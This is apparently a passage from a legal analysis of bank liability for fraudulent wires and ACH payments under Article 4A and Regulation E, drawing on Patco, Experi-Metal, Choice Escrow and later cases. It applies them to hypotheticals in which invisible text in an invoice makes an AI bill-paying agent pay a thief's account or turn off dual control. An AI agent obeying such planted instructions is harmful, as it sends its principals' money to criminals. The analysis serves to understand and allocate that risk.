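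Ocean Bank rated its online service as high risk. By January 2007 it had installed the premium version of a security product that its technology supplier, Jack Henry, had developed to meet the guidance. The product required passwords, recognized the customer's computers, compared each transaction with the customer's habits and gave it a risk score. A score above 750 triggered security questions. The bank could also set an amount above which every payment triggered them, whatever its score.

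This design works only if the questions are rare. Thieves often steal credentials with a keylogger, a hidden program that records what someone types. If a customer answers security questions only when something looks odd, a keylogger may never record the answers before somebody finds and removes it. The bank first set the threshold for asking them at $100,000, which Patco's payroll never approached. In June 2008 it lowered the threshold to $1 for all its business customers, to catch small frauds. From then on Patco's staff typed their answers with every payment, and a keylogger could record the answers along with the password.

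The change also made the risk scores useless. A high score only triggered the security questions, which every payment now triggered anyway. A payment that scored 790 faced the same checks as the weekly payroll.

Lynch concluded that the bank had raised the risk of fraud and done nothing to offset it, although it could have reviewed the flagged payments or called the customer. By May 2009 many other New England community banks gave business customers tokens, small devices that generate one-time passwords, and banks without tokens commonly had staff check suspicious payments. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same Jack Henry product had added manual review or some other safeguard. Ocean Bank also knew of the danger, since it had already seen at least two frauds in which the culprit gave the right answers to the security questions.

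The bank argued that it had tailored its system to Patco by building a profile of the company's habits. The court answered that the bank did nothing with the profile. By applying the same $1 rule to every business, the bank also ignored Article 4A's instruction to consider the size, type and frequency of the particular customer's payments.

The court stressed that it was condemning the "collective failures" and no single one of them. Later banks can distinguish the decision more easily as a result, because a bank can admit to one of the failures and deny the rest. But a bank cannot rely on having bought a respectable product, because the court looked at how Ocean Bank ran the product, and federal guidance had told banks to adjust their security as threats changed.

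### What the First Circuit left open

The appeals court reversed the judgment for the bank but also refused to enter one for Patco, so Patco did not get its money from this ruling. The court sent the case back to the trial court and hinted that the parties might do better to settle.

The court left open whether a business customer has duties even when the bank's procedure is unreasonable. Lynch wrote that Article 4A "does not appear to be a one-way street," and that such duties might either defeat a claim or reduce the damages. The only duty she identified was to discover and report an unauthorized order within a reasonable time. The parties also disagreed about facts that might matter here. Patco said it had asked for email alerts and never learned that they existed, while the bank said it had announced them.

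They also disagreed about the evidence. Patco's consultant found traces of Zeus, a well-known program for stealing bank credentials, but the scan that found it also deleted the key needed to read its settings, so nobody could establish what the malware had captured or whether it had caused the fraud. A company that discovers an injected payment could easily repeat this mistake by resetting its agent or clearing the infected mailbox before anyone copies the logs.

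In the invoice example, the bank would use the open question to argue that the manufacturer failed to protect itself by letting one agent enter bank details, approve invoices and release payments. Article 4A gives that argument little support, since the only penalty it states is the lost interest, but the First Circuit did not reject the argument.

Patco had sued on six grounds, and five survived the appeal in some form. Besides the Article 4A claim, the court revived the claims for breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty, because a bank can take on higher duties than the statute sets. It also revived the unjust enrichment and conversion claims, which the trial court had dismissed only because it found the bank's procedure reasonable. Only the negligence claim failed, because Article 4A already defines how much care each side owes. The contract ruling could help a manufacturer whose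 bank had promised in writing to question unfamiliar payees. New York law is less favorable to customers, and the University at Buffalo School of Law outline warns that Article 4A may also bar a separate contract claim there.

### One injected wire

The manufacturer's bank would have seen much less than Ocean Bank did.

| What the bank could see | Patco's fraudulent payments | The injected wire |
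|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Correct | Correct |
| Device and internet address | Never used by Patco before | The agent's usual ones |
| Payee | Many strangers | A familiar vendor's name with a new account number |
| Amount | Up to three times the largest payroll | $180,000, perhaps normal for this vendor |
| Timing | Almost every working day instead of weekly | One wire at an ordinary time |

Only the new account and the size of the payment stand out, and the size may not stand out much if the manufacturer regularly buys that much steel. A risk engine like Ocean Bank's, which gave weight to the device and the address, might have scored this wire close to normal.

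So the bank's best reply is that it had no warning to ignore, since vendors often change banks and businesses routinely pay new accounts. The First Circuit found against Ocean Bank only after identifying a series of failures, and the manufacturer can point to one at most.

The manufacturer would do better to rely on the court's reasoning about the security questions. The questions failed as a second check because whatever captured the password could also capture the answers. An agent creates the same weakness because it supplies every credential itself, so a second login code adds no protection against an injected instruction. On this argument, a bank that knows its customer has replaced a clerk with an agent would be relying on a check it had reason to think useless, as Ocean Bank did.

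Ocean Bank, however, had received notices of rising fraud that used keyloggers, and it had attributed at least two incidents on its own system to either keyloggers or internal fraud. There is no comparable record of injected payments at banks, so the manufacturer would have to use published warnings and tests to prove what its bank knew. If the bank thought a clerk held the login, or if similar banks don't normally confirm new account numbers, I expect a court would find the procedure reasonable.

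The answer changes if the bank's software gave a high risk score to a large payment to a new account and the bank released the money without anyone looking, which is the central fact of Patco. The bank could still argue that one unread alert is not a collective failure, but it could no longer claim that it had no warning. It also couldn't count a daily cap on the agent's spending as part of its security procedure, because the courts in Patco held that transfer limits are not a security procedure.

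Even if the manufacturer won completely on this point, it might not recover the $150,000, because the bank could still try to prove that the manufacturer authorized the order. That argument is serious because the manufacturer itself told the agent to pay bills, whereas it would be hopeless if a burglar had sent the order with a stolen password.

### Ninety-three wires from Experi-Metal

Experi-Metal made metal parts for the car industry in Macomb County, Michigan. Its bank, Comerica, was the thirty-first largest in the country and protected online wires with a secure token as well as a login. Judge Duggan decided *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank* in June 2011 after a six-day trial without a jury, and these facts come from his decision.

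On the morning of January 22, 2009, an Experi-Metal vice president forwarded an email to the company's controller, Keith Maslowski. The email appeared to come from Comerica and asked the recipient to fill in a customer form. At about 7:35 Maslowski followed the link and typed his login details and the code from his token into a fake website, and the thief used them at once.

Over the next six and a half hours, the thief sent 93 wires totaling $1,901,269, most of them to banks in places such as Russia and Estonia. (The opinion's conclusion gives the number as 97.) The two accounts from which Experi-Metal could send wires together held only about $546,000 that morning. To get more, the thief moved over $5.6 million between the accounts of the company and its president's family. Of that, $5 million came from a payroll account with a zero balance, which Comerica allowed to be overdrawn.

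Comerica learned of the fraud only when JPMorgan Chase, which had handled some of the wires, called at about 11:30 to report six suspicious transfers to Moscow. A Comerica employee then called Experi-Metal and learned that it had sent no wires that day. At 12:24 the bank placed a hold on the accounts, and a minute later it disabled the company's logins. This did not disconnect the thief, who had already signed in and who entered fifteen more wires before the session ended at 2:05. Comerica stopped or recovered all of these except one for $49,300.

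The final loss was $561,399. Only $49,300 of it came from wires entered after the hold, so more than 90% was lost because the bank failed to notice the fraud earlier in the day.

### How Comerica lost on good faith

Before the trial, Comerica had won most of the legal points, including a 2010 ruling that its security procedure was commercially reasonable. The lawyer David Navetta told KrebsOnSecurity (2011) that the court found the procedure reasonable because Experi-Metal had agreed in its contract that it was. The quality of the token had little bearing on the ruling. Patco's contract likewise treated use of the password as authentication of every transaction, but the First Circuit examined the bank's system anyway. A manufacturer whose bank asks it to sign such a clause for its AI agent would be better protected in a court that follows the First Circuit.

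The court had also ruled that the thief got the credentials from Experi-Metal's own employee, so the company could not recover under section 4A-203. At trial it found that Maslowski had authority to send wires, although the company's president testified that she had tried to revoke that authority. The finding meant only that Comerica had followed its procedure when it accepted Maslowski's credentials, and it did not make the thief's wires authorized orders. Similarly, a bank that proves an AI agent's login carried the power to send wires has not yet proved that the customer authorized a particular wire.

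Comerica (2011) argued in its trial brief that the customer was responsible for wires sent with the customer's credentials if they had passed a reasonable procedure and the bank had accepted them in good faith. The deciding issue was good faith, which has two parts under Article 4A.

The first is honesty in fact, a subjective test that courts have called the "pure heart and empty head" standard because an honest person passes it no matter how foolish he is. Nobody accused Comerica's staff of dishonesty.

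The second part is an objective test of whether the bank observed reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Duggan found very little authority on what this means and borrowed a method from Maine's highest court. A judge first asks whether the bank's conduct met industry standards for that kind of transaction, and then whether those standards were reasonable and intended to produce fair dealing. A bank therefore can't defend an unfair practice by showing that all its competitors do the same.

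Experi-Metal's expert said that industry standards required Comerica to score transactions for fraud, which would have stopped the wires immediately. The judge was not persuaded, because the expert named only a few banks that did this and could not say when they had started. There was therefore no proof that banks of Comerica's size were doing it in January 2009.

But Comerica had the burden of proof, and its evidence was worse. That evidence focused on the honesty of the bank's staff. Its expert on how quickly banks should respond to phishing admitted that he had no experience with online wires, and the judge disregarded his opinion on that question. Without reliable evidence of what fair dealing required, the bank had not shown that it dealt fairly. The judge added that he was "inclined to find" that a fair bank would have stopped the thief sooner, given the number and speed of the orders,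 the overdraft, the destinations, Experi-Metal's limited history of wires and the bank's knowledge of phishing attacks on its customers. Comerica told American Banker that it expected an appeals court to reverse the decision, according to *Judge Rules Against Bank in Business Phishing Case*.

A weakness in the judge's reasoning is that most of his list describes things a careful bank would have noticed, although the official comments he quoted say that fair dealing concerns the fairness of the bank's conduct, not how carefully it acted. The revised comments of 2022 say that a negligent bank can still act in good faith, which gives a bank today a stronger argument than Comerica had. But the bank still bears the burden of proof, so the comments help it less if it brings no competent witness.

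In the invoice example, the bank should pass the good-faith test fairly easily. It accepted one wire from a regular user, there was no overdraft, and nobody had called to warn it. It would still need a witness to describe how comparable banks treat payments by agents. That may be difficult while the practice is new, and under the approach in Experi-Metal, uncertainty about the standard counts against the bank.

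### Ninety payments in an hour

Suppose instead that the hidden text makes the manufacturer's agent send ninety wires of $2,000 each in one hour, all to accounts that the manufacturer has never paid. The total is still $180,000, but the pattern looks much more like the one in Experi-Metal. The agent is sending wires about six times as fast as the thief did at Comerica.

The bank's best reply is that speed is weak evidence of fraud when an AI agent sends the payments. Orders arriving seconds apart were suspicious in 2009 because no controller types that fast, but a business may buy an agent to pay ninety bills in an hour. The payments are also small, come from the usual machine, and don't exceed the account's balance. A bank that froze every burst of payments would also stop legitimate payment runs, and its customers would complain.

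The strength of this reply depends on the manufacturer's payment history. If its agent regularly pays a hundred vendors on the last day of the month, ninety payments in an hour may look ordinary except for the payees. If the agent normally sends five wires a day to the same dozen companies, ninety payments to strangers in an hour are as far out of pattern as anything in Patco, and a bank that knew the usual frequency of the orders would struggle to defend a procedure that ignored it. I think the manufacturer should make this its main argument, ahead of good faith, because the frequency of a customer's orders is one of the factors the judge must consider under the statute, while the revised comments have made good faith harder to contest.

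The agent's pace also limits what a bank can do after it learns of the fraud. Comerica took 54 minutes after JPMorgan's call to put a hold on the accounts. At ninety wires an hour, the agent would have sent 81 in that time. The bank could fairly argue that no human team works faster, but the manufacturer would answer that a bank that accepts orders from software therefore needs software that can stop them.

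If the bank did receive a warning during the fraud, the dispute would be about how it responded. Changing the agent's password might not be enough, as Comerica discovered, because an agent that is already connected may still be able to send payments. A bank that knew of the fraud and left the connection open would have trouble proving that it accepted the later wires in good faith.

### Later decisions

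Several later courts have ruled for banks without reaching the questions in Patco and Experi-Metal, because they found that the customer had authorized the payments. The clearest example is *Niram, Inc. v. Sterling National Bank* (Vyskocil, 2023), a case about a New Jersey contractor that was decided in New York. A fraudster took over the email account of Niram's president and used it to tell the company's controller to send wires to Singapore and Hong Kong. The controller started seventeen wires. The bank reversed one, and the other sixteen, totaling $8,571,390, went through. The bank required a second employee to approve each wire, and someone at Niram did so using the login of a colleague who had left. The bank allowed ten wires above the $500,000 limit on the account form because a bank employee had entered the limit as $750,000.

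The bank won on authorization alone, so the quality of its security procedure did not matter. Vyskocil drew on earlier cases with similar facts. In Harborview v. Cross River Bank (2022), a hacker posing as the chief executive tricked an accounting manager into sending wires. A New Jersey federal court held that the wires bound the company because the manager had authority to send them.

These precedents are more dangerous for the manufacturer than anything in Patco. Its bank would argue that an agent misled by an invoice is like a controller misled by an email. The manufacturer would answer that Niram's controller knew which accounts she was paying and chose to pay them, while nobody at the manufacturer made that choice. It could also cite *Essilor Intl v JPMorgan Chase* (2023), in which about $272 million was stolen from an eyewear company's account. An employee who could start wires had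 misused a colleague's credentials to approve them. JPMorgan argued that two valid approvals made the wires authorized, but the court refused to dismiss the claim. According to JD Supra, Essilor also alleged that the account had exceeded its overdraft limit at least nine times, a warning sign much like the one in Experi-Metal.

Essilor shows that correct credentials do not prove that a payment was authorized. But it is only a partial match for a payment caused by prompt injection. The employee in Essilor was stealing from his employer and knew he had no right to give the second approval, while an injected agent uses only credentials that its owner gave it.

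Customers have had little success using other claims to get around Article 4A. In Forrence Orchards v. TD Bank (February 2025), a New York federal court dismissed a customer's whole case over unauthorized transfers. The customer complained that its bank had failed to act both before and after the fraud, but the court treated Article 4A as the exclusive law on the subject, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Bad Apples*. The association's *Crossed Wires* reports that another New York court refused that year to impose a duty to warn customers about suspicious wires they had authorized themselves. Unread alerts can matter less when the defendant is the thief's bank. In Studco v. 1st Advantage, the Fourth Circuit refused to hold such a bank liable merely because it should have known of the fraud (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025).

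The most important recent limit on bank liability comes from the Eastern District of Michigan, which also decided Experi-Metal. On July 30, 2026, the court dismissed Hegira Health v. Fifth Third Bank (ABA Banking Journal, *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit*, 2026). An impostor posing as one of the bank's fraud officers had obtained a health company's credentials and administrative access. Someone then changed the account's settings so that one user could approve wires instead of two, and the bank sent 14 wires totaling about $2.09 million to beneficiaries who all shared one Miami address.

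Hegira argued that the bank's fraud engine, risk scores and alerts should have caught the fraud. The judge dismissed the case because Hegira had not alleged that the parties agreed to use those tools, and Article 4A recognizes a security procedure only if the bank and the customer agreed to it. The ruling, as the journal reports it, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the statute. If the parties agreed on no procedure at all, the orders cannot count as verified, and the bank should have to refund them unless the customer authorized them.

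Hegira and Patco can both be correctly decided if missing safeguards play a different role in each case. The plaintiff in Hegira treated the fraud engine as the security procedure and complained that the bank had failed to follow it. Patco challenged the procedure the bank used, and the First Circuit counted the lack of tokens and manual review as evidence that the procedure was inadequate, without asking whether the bank had promised Patco either one. A manufacturer suing over ninety injected wires should therefore identify the login as the agreed procedure and argue that a login alone was unreasonable for an agent with that payment history. If it complains only that the bank's monitoring should have stopped the wires, a court that follows Hegira could dismiss the case before the manufacturer sees the bank's risk scores.

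## Choice Escrow: the customer that declined a second approval

Ocean Bank lost in Patco partly because it had no working safeguard against a thief who could copy whatever a customer typed. Ten months after the Patco thefts, a thief stole from a BancorpSouth Bank customer in much the same way, but this time the bank won. BancorpSouth had offered the customer dual control, which requires a second authorized person to approve each payment, and the customer had declined it in writing. A business that wants an AI agent to pay its bills unattended may well decline dual control too.

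### A $440,000 wire to Cyprus

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money in property sales and wired it to the sellers at closing. It sent the wires through InView, BancorpSouth's online banking service. In the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), Judge Wollman describes four safeguards that the bank made available:

- Each user had an ID and a password.
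- A program called PassMark recognized each user's computer by its internet address and by details such as its browser and time zone. Anyone signing in from another computer had to answer security questions.
- A customer could cap the total it wired in a day.
- Under dual control, each order waited in a queue until a second user signed in with separate credentials and approved it.

Choice used only the first two. The bank normally required dual control, so it had Choice sign a waiver on May 6, 2009. In the waiver, which the trial judge quotes in the Western District of Missouri's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2013), Choice acknowledged that anyone who obtained a user's ID and password could wire its money to any bank, and that Choice would probably not get the money back.

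That November, Jim Payne of Choice sent the bank a warning he had received about malware that steals passwords and wires money abroad. He asked whether the bank could limit wires to foreign banks. Ashley Kester of BancorpSouth replied that it couldn't block foreign wires alone. She again recommended dual control, which would prevent a thief with only one user's credentials from sending a wire. Payne thought this sounded like a good precaution, but he declined after she explained that every wire would need two people. A colleague was often alone in the office, and he wrote that dual control would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words."

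Malware later gave a thief the credentials of Brooke Black, one of Choice's two authorized users, and let the thief imitate her computer. Around noon on March 17, 2010, the thief ordered a $440,000 wire to an account in Cyprus in the name of Brolaw Services, which Choice had never heard of. The order passed both checks. A bank employee confirmed that the form was complete and released the wire at 12:54. The bank's system faxed Choice a receipt within a minute, but someone moved the fax to a shipping table, where an employee found it the next morning. The bank sought help from the FBI, the State Department and the US embassy in Cyprus, but recovered nothing.

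### How an unused safeguard protected the bank

Choice conceded that the bank had followed its security procedure, so the case depended largely on whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. The trial judge relied on section 4A-202(c), which covers customers who refuse a reasonable procedure and agree in writing to bear the risk of a weaker one. He found that agreement partly in a separate contract, in which Choice assumed "full responsibility and risk of loss" for transfers the bank made in good faith through InView.

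The Eighth Circuit affirmed for slightly different reasons. It assessed all four safeguards together, including the two that Choice had declined. Under its reading, a judge considers the safeguards the bank and the customer agreed to use, and also any the bank offered and the customer declined, as long as the customer agreed in writing to be bound by orders that passed another procedure. Bernstein Shur, the law firm that represented Patco, explained the ruling in ECLR (2014) as a direct application of 4A-202(c). The difference is small, because under either view the bank needed the written agreement and an offer that was reasonable for this customer.

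Choice argued that it had not agreed to PassMark because no contract mentioned it. The court answered that conduct can create an agreement, and that nobody could use InView without registering for PassMark. A customer in Hegira Health's position could use the same reasoning to argue that it had agreed to its bank's fraud checks, but only if it had known about them.

The court's decision depended on dual control, which requires a second employee to approve a payment. The court accepted that by 2010 malware could defeat passwords and device recognition together, so those two checks might have been inadequate alone. With dual control, a thief would also need the second employee's credentials, and two employees are unlikely to fall for the same scam. An unfamiliar payment order awaiting approval would also alert the company. According to the trial judge, the experts agreed that dual control would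 probably have prevented this fraud.

Choice replied that it had too few employees for dual control, but the court was not persuaded. The employee who was often alone was not an authorized user, so she couldn't send wires with or without dual control. The two authorized users worked full time, so one could enter a wire in the morning and the other could approve it in the afternoon. An escrow company also usually knows its closing dates in advance, and Choice could have authorized a third employee.

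### No duty to review every wire

Choice also argued that a reasonable procedure must include a person who checks every order for irregularities, because the statute refers to the size, type and frequency of a customer's orders. The court held that those words guide a judge assessing the procedure as a whole and do not require a bank to examine each order. It added that the statute's examples of security procedures, such as codes and callbacks, don't distinguish between orders in this way. The bank had roughly 400,000 checking account customers and handled tens of thousands of wires, and a senior vice president testified that reviewing each wire would be impracticable.

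This holding is limited. The court refused to require human review at every bank, and separately found that Choice had no evidence that BancorpSouth needed it. Choice's expert had written only that such analysis "could be a very effective aid." A customer could still rely on proof that comparable banks now use software to screen for unusual wires, since general banking practice is one of the statutory factors.

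To assess good faith, the Eighth Circuit asked whether the bank's employees had handled the order as the customer could reasonably expect. It declined to use the Maine test that the judge in Experi-Metal had applied, partly because critics say that test confuses fair dealing with due care. Under the Eighth Circuit's approach, a court has little to examine if software applies the agreed checks and employees have little discretion. Choice knew that the employees only routed wires that had already passed those checks. It pointed out that the thief had written "invoice:equipment" in the memo line, which made little sense for an escrow company, but the court did not expect employees to remember every customer's business. The same approach would benefit a bank that accepts an agent's wires through an automated channel.

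A bank must also obey its customer's written restrictions, and Choice argued that Payne's email about foreign wires was such a restriction. The court read the email as a question, and Payne had accepted in his deposition that it was one. A deployer that wants its bank to reject wires to new accounts should therefore give the bank a written instruction and confirm that the bank's system can carry it out.

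### The bank's legal fees

BancorpSouth also filed a counterclaim for its legal fees. Choice had agreed by contract to indemnify the bank for claims, losses and costs related to the bank's services, "including reasonable attorney's fees," provided the bank had met its obligations under another section of the contract. The trial court dismissed the counterclaim because such a clause could force a customer to give back a refund that Article 4A entitles it to.

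The Eighth Circuit reversed the dismissal. The bank was claiming only its legal fees, and Article 4A has no rule on who pays for litigation, so the court found no conflict between the statute and the clause. It did not decide whether a bank could use the rest of the clause to pass on the fraud loss itself.

These fees can be large. In *Salt and Light Energy Equipment L.L.C. v. Origin Bancorp, Incorporated* (2026), a dispute over a $3 million line of credit, the Fifth Circuit let a bank keep $909,334.10 in legal fees under an indemnity clause in its loan agreement. That is about six times the $150,000 that the manufacturer in the invoice example lost after the banks recovered the rest of its $180,000 wire. The manufacturer has a respectable but untested argument under section 4A-203, but a clause like this could make it too expensive to try.

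### Whether the decision conflicts with Patco

The two courts reached opposite results mainly because the facts differed. In the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the court noted that the rule on declined procedures did not apply, so Ocean Bank had to defend the system it actually ran. That system had flagged the thefts, but nobody had reviewed the flags. BancorpSouth had no comparable warning. The thief appeared to be using Black's own computer, and Choice had sent more than 250 wires in ten months, some over $400,000, with no regular pattern of amount, recipient or destination. The thefts from Patco's account were much easier to spot against its small Friday payroll.

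But the courts disagree about the law. The First Circuit read the statute's reference to the size, type and frequency of a customer's orders as an instruction to banks, one that Ocean Bank had ignored. The Eighth Circuit read it as an instruction to judges and saw nothing wrong with using a single effective procedure for most customers. The First Circuit also refused to count transfer limits as a security procedure, while the Eighth Circuit counted them without discussion because Choice had not objected. A bank that relies on a daily cap to limit what a customer's agent can send would prefer the Eighth Circuit's approach, but the decision is weak authority on transfer limits because nobody argued the point.

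Together, the cases also give banks an awkward incentive not to buy risk-scoring systems. The First Circuit faulted Ocean Bank for not reviewing suspicious payments when it could have, but a bank without a risk-scoring system has no alerts to ignore. Such a bank would still lose if its security fell below prevailing standards, so the advantage shrinks as risk scoring becomes more common. Both courts applied state law, and a state court could reject either reading.

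### When an agent pays without human approval

Suppose the manufacturer's treasurer declined the bank's offer of dual control so that the agent could pay bills overnight. The treasurer also signed an agreement binding the manufacturer to any order sent with the agent's login, authorized or not. If dual control was reasonable for the manufacturer, the case is the same as Choice Escrow, except that an agent replaces the employee.

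The manufacturer could still invoke section 4A-203, which Choice did not. The Western District of Missouri observed that the section would not have helped Choice, because the thief had apparently hacked into Black's computer. The thief in the manufacturer's case only sent an invoice, and it is unsettled whether that counts as gaining access to the company's payment system.

The manufacturer might also argue that it had accepted the risk of a stolen password, which Choice's waiver described, but not the risk of prompt injection. This argument is weak under the statute, which requires only an agreement to be bound by "any payment order, whether or not authorized." But the drafters had in mind "an informed customer," and the comments printed by the South Carolina Senate protect a bank that accepts a customer's refusal "so long as the customer is made aware of the risk."

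Choice was unusually well informed because the bank had explained the danger to it twice. Patco's lawyer, Daniel Mitchell, told BankInfoSecurity (2013) that business customers generally don't review the long forms in which banks describe their security, much less discuss them. A bank that wants a dependable waiver should therefore name the agent in it and explain what hidden instructions can do.

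In some states, the waiver no longer has to be on paper. New York now lets the customer accept the risk "in a record," while the old law required writing, according to the New York State Senate. The Oklahoma Bar Journal describes the same change as part of the uniform amendments. A treasurer could therefore accept the risk on a settings page, if the page stated plainly what the company was agreeing to. Letting the agent's own login change that setting would be dangerous, because a planted instruction could make the agent switch off dual control and then order the payment. The bank would then struggle to show that the customer had refused dual control.

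Choice Escrow helps a bank much less if the deployer turned off an approval step that the bank never offered. Freshfields (2026) describes payment models in which software decides without meaningful human review, and others in which the customer has to check and confirm what the agent proposes. If the agent's supplier provides the confirmation step, a deployer that disables it has not refused a security procedure offered by its bank. The bank would have to defend the login on the ordinary factors, and it may not know that the approval step existed.

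### Dual control for a customer that wants automation

A deployer could argue that dual control never suited it, because it bought an agent so that nobody would have to approve payments. The law gives this argument some support. The bank can rely on a customer's refusal only if the refused procedure was reasonable for that customer, and the drafters add that it must be "suitable for use by that customer."

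This argument is probably weak for the manufacturer. Choice also found dual control inconvenient, but the court asked whether the company could have worked with it despite the inconvenience. Steel bills are rarely due within the hour, so an employee could approve the day's wires every afternoon, and the agent would still do the reading, matching and data entry. The customer's wishes are also one of the statutory factors, so a bank that agreed to unattended payments at the customer's request can cite that request in its defense.

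The argument is much stronger for a business whose agent sends thousands of small payments a day. Nobody could examine them all, so a bank that offered only individual approval would be offering something the customer couldn't use. The drafters accepted in 1989 that banks could not test each order in a large batch sent through an automated clearing house, and that such batches needed a different kind of procedure. An International Monetary Fund note discusses tiered human involvement as one way to reduce the risks of agentic payments. A bank could, for example, let the agent pay known accounts by itself and require a person's approval for new ones. A business that refused that offer would find it harder to argue that its payments were too automated for human approval.

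### A second agent as the second approver

A deployer might accept dual control and give the second login to another AI agent. Whether this satisfies the procedure depends on the bank's terms. The Eighth Circuit described the approver as a second authorized user with a separate ID and password, which software can have, but the trial judge referred to two individuals. Software does not meet the definition of a person in the Uniform Law Commission's text of the commercial code, but that doesn't settle the question because Article 4A does not define dual control.

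If the contract requires a human approver, the deployer gains nothing by pointing out that it failed to use one. The bank would have received two valid approvals, and the amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025) allows the duty to use a human approver to fall on the customer.

The deployer has a better case if the bank knowingly enrolled two agents and called it dual control. The Eighth Circuit valued the second approval because one scam was unlikely to fool two employees. If hidden text misleads an agent once in a hundred attempts, two agents that fail independently would both be misled once in ten thousand. But a copy of the same model reading the same invoice would probably make the same mistake, so its approval would add almost no protection. A different program that only compares the account number with the vendor's record, without seeing the invoice,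 would be a more independent check.

### Approving from the agent's summary

A human approver may also miss an injected payment. At Choice, an order to Brolaw would have stood out in the queue because nobody there had heard of the company. But the manufacturer's approver would see a wire for the full $180,000 to a familiar steel vendor, matched to an open purchase order. If the agent prepared the summary for the approver and left out the change of account, the approver would have no reason to stop the payment.

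The manufacturer could use this to argue that the dual control it refused would have been useless, and so was never a reasonable alternative. Showing that dual control would have failed on this occasion would not be enough, because the rule on declined procedures applies whether or not the rejected safeguard would have stopped the fraud. The bank's answer depends on what its approval screen displays. If the screen shows the beneficiary's account number and marks it as new, the approver can check it against the vendor's file without relying on the agent. If the approver sees only what the agent passes along, the second approval has the same weakness as Patco's security questions, because whatever defeats the first check also defeats the second.

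A careless approval can leave the manufacturer worse off than no approval. Once an employee with authority approves the wire, the bank can cite Niram, where a deceived employee's orders bound the company, and argue that the manufacturer authorized the payment. The manufacturer would reply that its employee had agreed to pay the vendor, not the thief, but that is hard to defend if the screen showed the thief's account number. Even if a court accepted the reply, the manufacturer would probably lose its argument under section 4A-203, because the approver was entrusted with the company's payments.

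## Consumers' agents: Regulation E and the account terms banks rewrote in 2026

Choice Escrow lost its money largely because of a form it had signed. Banks are much less able to shift losses onto consumers by contract, because most electronic payments from personal accounts fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, the federal rule that implements it. The act caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorized payment, however good the bank's security was. But the cap does not apply if the consumer gave whoever made the payment access to the account, and consumers usually have to give an AI agent that access before it can pay their bills.

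The fraud in the invoice example could also happen to a household. A homeowner gives an AI agent the login to her checking account and tells it to pay her bills. A thief emails her a $4,000 invoice that seems to come from the roofer she has hired, with the thief's account number in invisible text, and the agent sends the money to that account by ACH. Her bank bears nearly all of the loss if the payment is unauthorized under Regulation E, and she bears it if the payment is authorized.

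### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

Section 1005.2(m) of Regulation E, which Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes, defines an unauthorized transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer ..." and from which the consumer receives no benefit. Three kinds of transfer fall outside the definition:

- transfers by a person to whom the consumer furnished the access device, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized
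- transfers that the consumer, or someone acting with the consumer, makes with fraudulent intent
- transfers by the bank or its employees

An access device is anything a consumer can use to order payments from the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* gives debit cards, PINs and codes for telephone transfers as examples. An online banking login also fits the definition.

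For transfers that meet the definition, the United States Code's *Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2015) limits the consumer's loss according to how quickly the consumer reports the problem:

| When the consumer tells the bank | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning about the loss or theft of the card or login | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the fraud | No limit on transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

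In the roofer example, the homeowner would therefore lose at most $50 if she called the bank promptly. She could argue that she owes nothing, because nobody lost or stole her login. The 60-day rule could cost her more if the agent saves the thief's account number and keeps paying it every month while she ignores her statements.

A consumer's carelessness does not raise these caps. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, they still apply to a consumer who writes a PIN on a debit card. The bank must investigate a reported error, and in court it has the burden of proving that the consumer authorized the transfer. Regulation E has no equivalent of the Article 4A defense of a reasonable security procedure. So the bank in the roofer example has to show that the payment was authorized or fits one of the exceptions. It cannot argue that its login check was sound, or that trusting an AI agent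 with a checking account was foolish.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* explains how the exception for furnished access applies. If a consumer gives someone an access device and authority to make transfers, and that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is fully liable until the bank learns that the authority has ended. The usual example is a relative who borrows a debit card to withdraw $50 and takes $500. But if someone obtains the access device through fraud or robbery, the transfers are unauthorized, even if the consumer handed it over.

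### The case that the homeowner must pay

The bank would argue that the roofer example is the same as the debit-card case, because the homeowner furnished her login to the agent, the agent exceeded its authority by paying a stranger, and nobody had told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group of retail banks, warns in its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make." The paper draws on a two-day meeting in the fall of 2025 that included banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Goodwin takes much the same view of liability.

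The policy behind the exception also favors the bank. A consumer chooses whom to trust with an account and can supervise that person, while the bank sees only a correct login. The homeowner chose the agent and decided which mailbox it could read, and she could have asked it to check with her before paying a new account.

But the exception covers access furnished to a "person," which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, and the agent is neither. The bank's argument therefore depends on where the agent ran, which the bank must establish first. If the supplier ran the agent on its own servers, the bank can say that the homeowner furnished her login to the supplier, which is an organization. If she ran it on her own laptop, she may not have furnished access to anyone. The bank would then argue that she made the payment herself with software, just as she would with a budgeting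 program, so no "person other than the consumer" initiated it.

### The case that the bank must pay

The homeowner would answer that the thief initiated the transfer. He is not the consumer, she never gave him authority, and she received no benefit because her roofer is still waiting for $4,000. She furnished her login to the agent or its supplier, but never to the thief, so the exception does not cover a transfer he initiated.

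It is hard to say whether the thief initiated the payment, because neither the act nor the regulation defines "initiated." Suppose a thief put malware on the homeowner's laptop and used it to send money while she was logged in. Few banks would say she initiated that payment, although it came from her machine and her session. The homeowner would argue that invisible text in an invoice did the same thing to her agent. The bank would reply that malware carries out a thief's commands directly, whereas the agent read the invoice and decided to pay, so the thief deceived the agent but did not operate it.

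The thief's role varies with the attack. In the roofer example, he sent the invoice that started the payment. If he had only altered the account number on a genuine bill the agent was already going to pay, it would be harder to say that he initiated the payment. The homeowner's argument would be strongest if the hidden text had made the agent pay a bill that never existed, because her instructions covered only her real bills.

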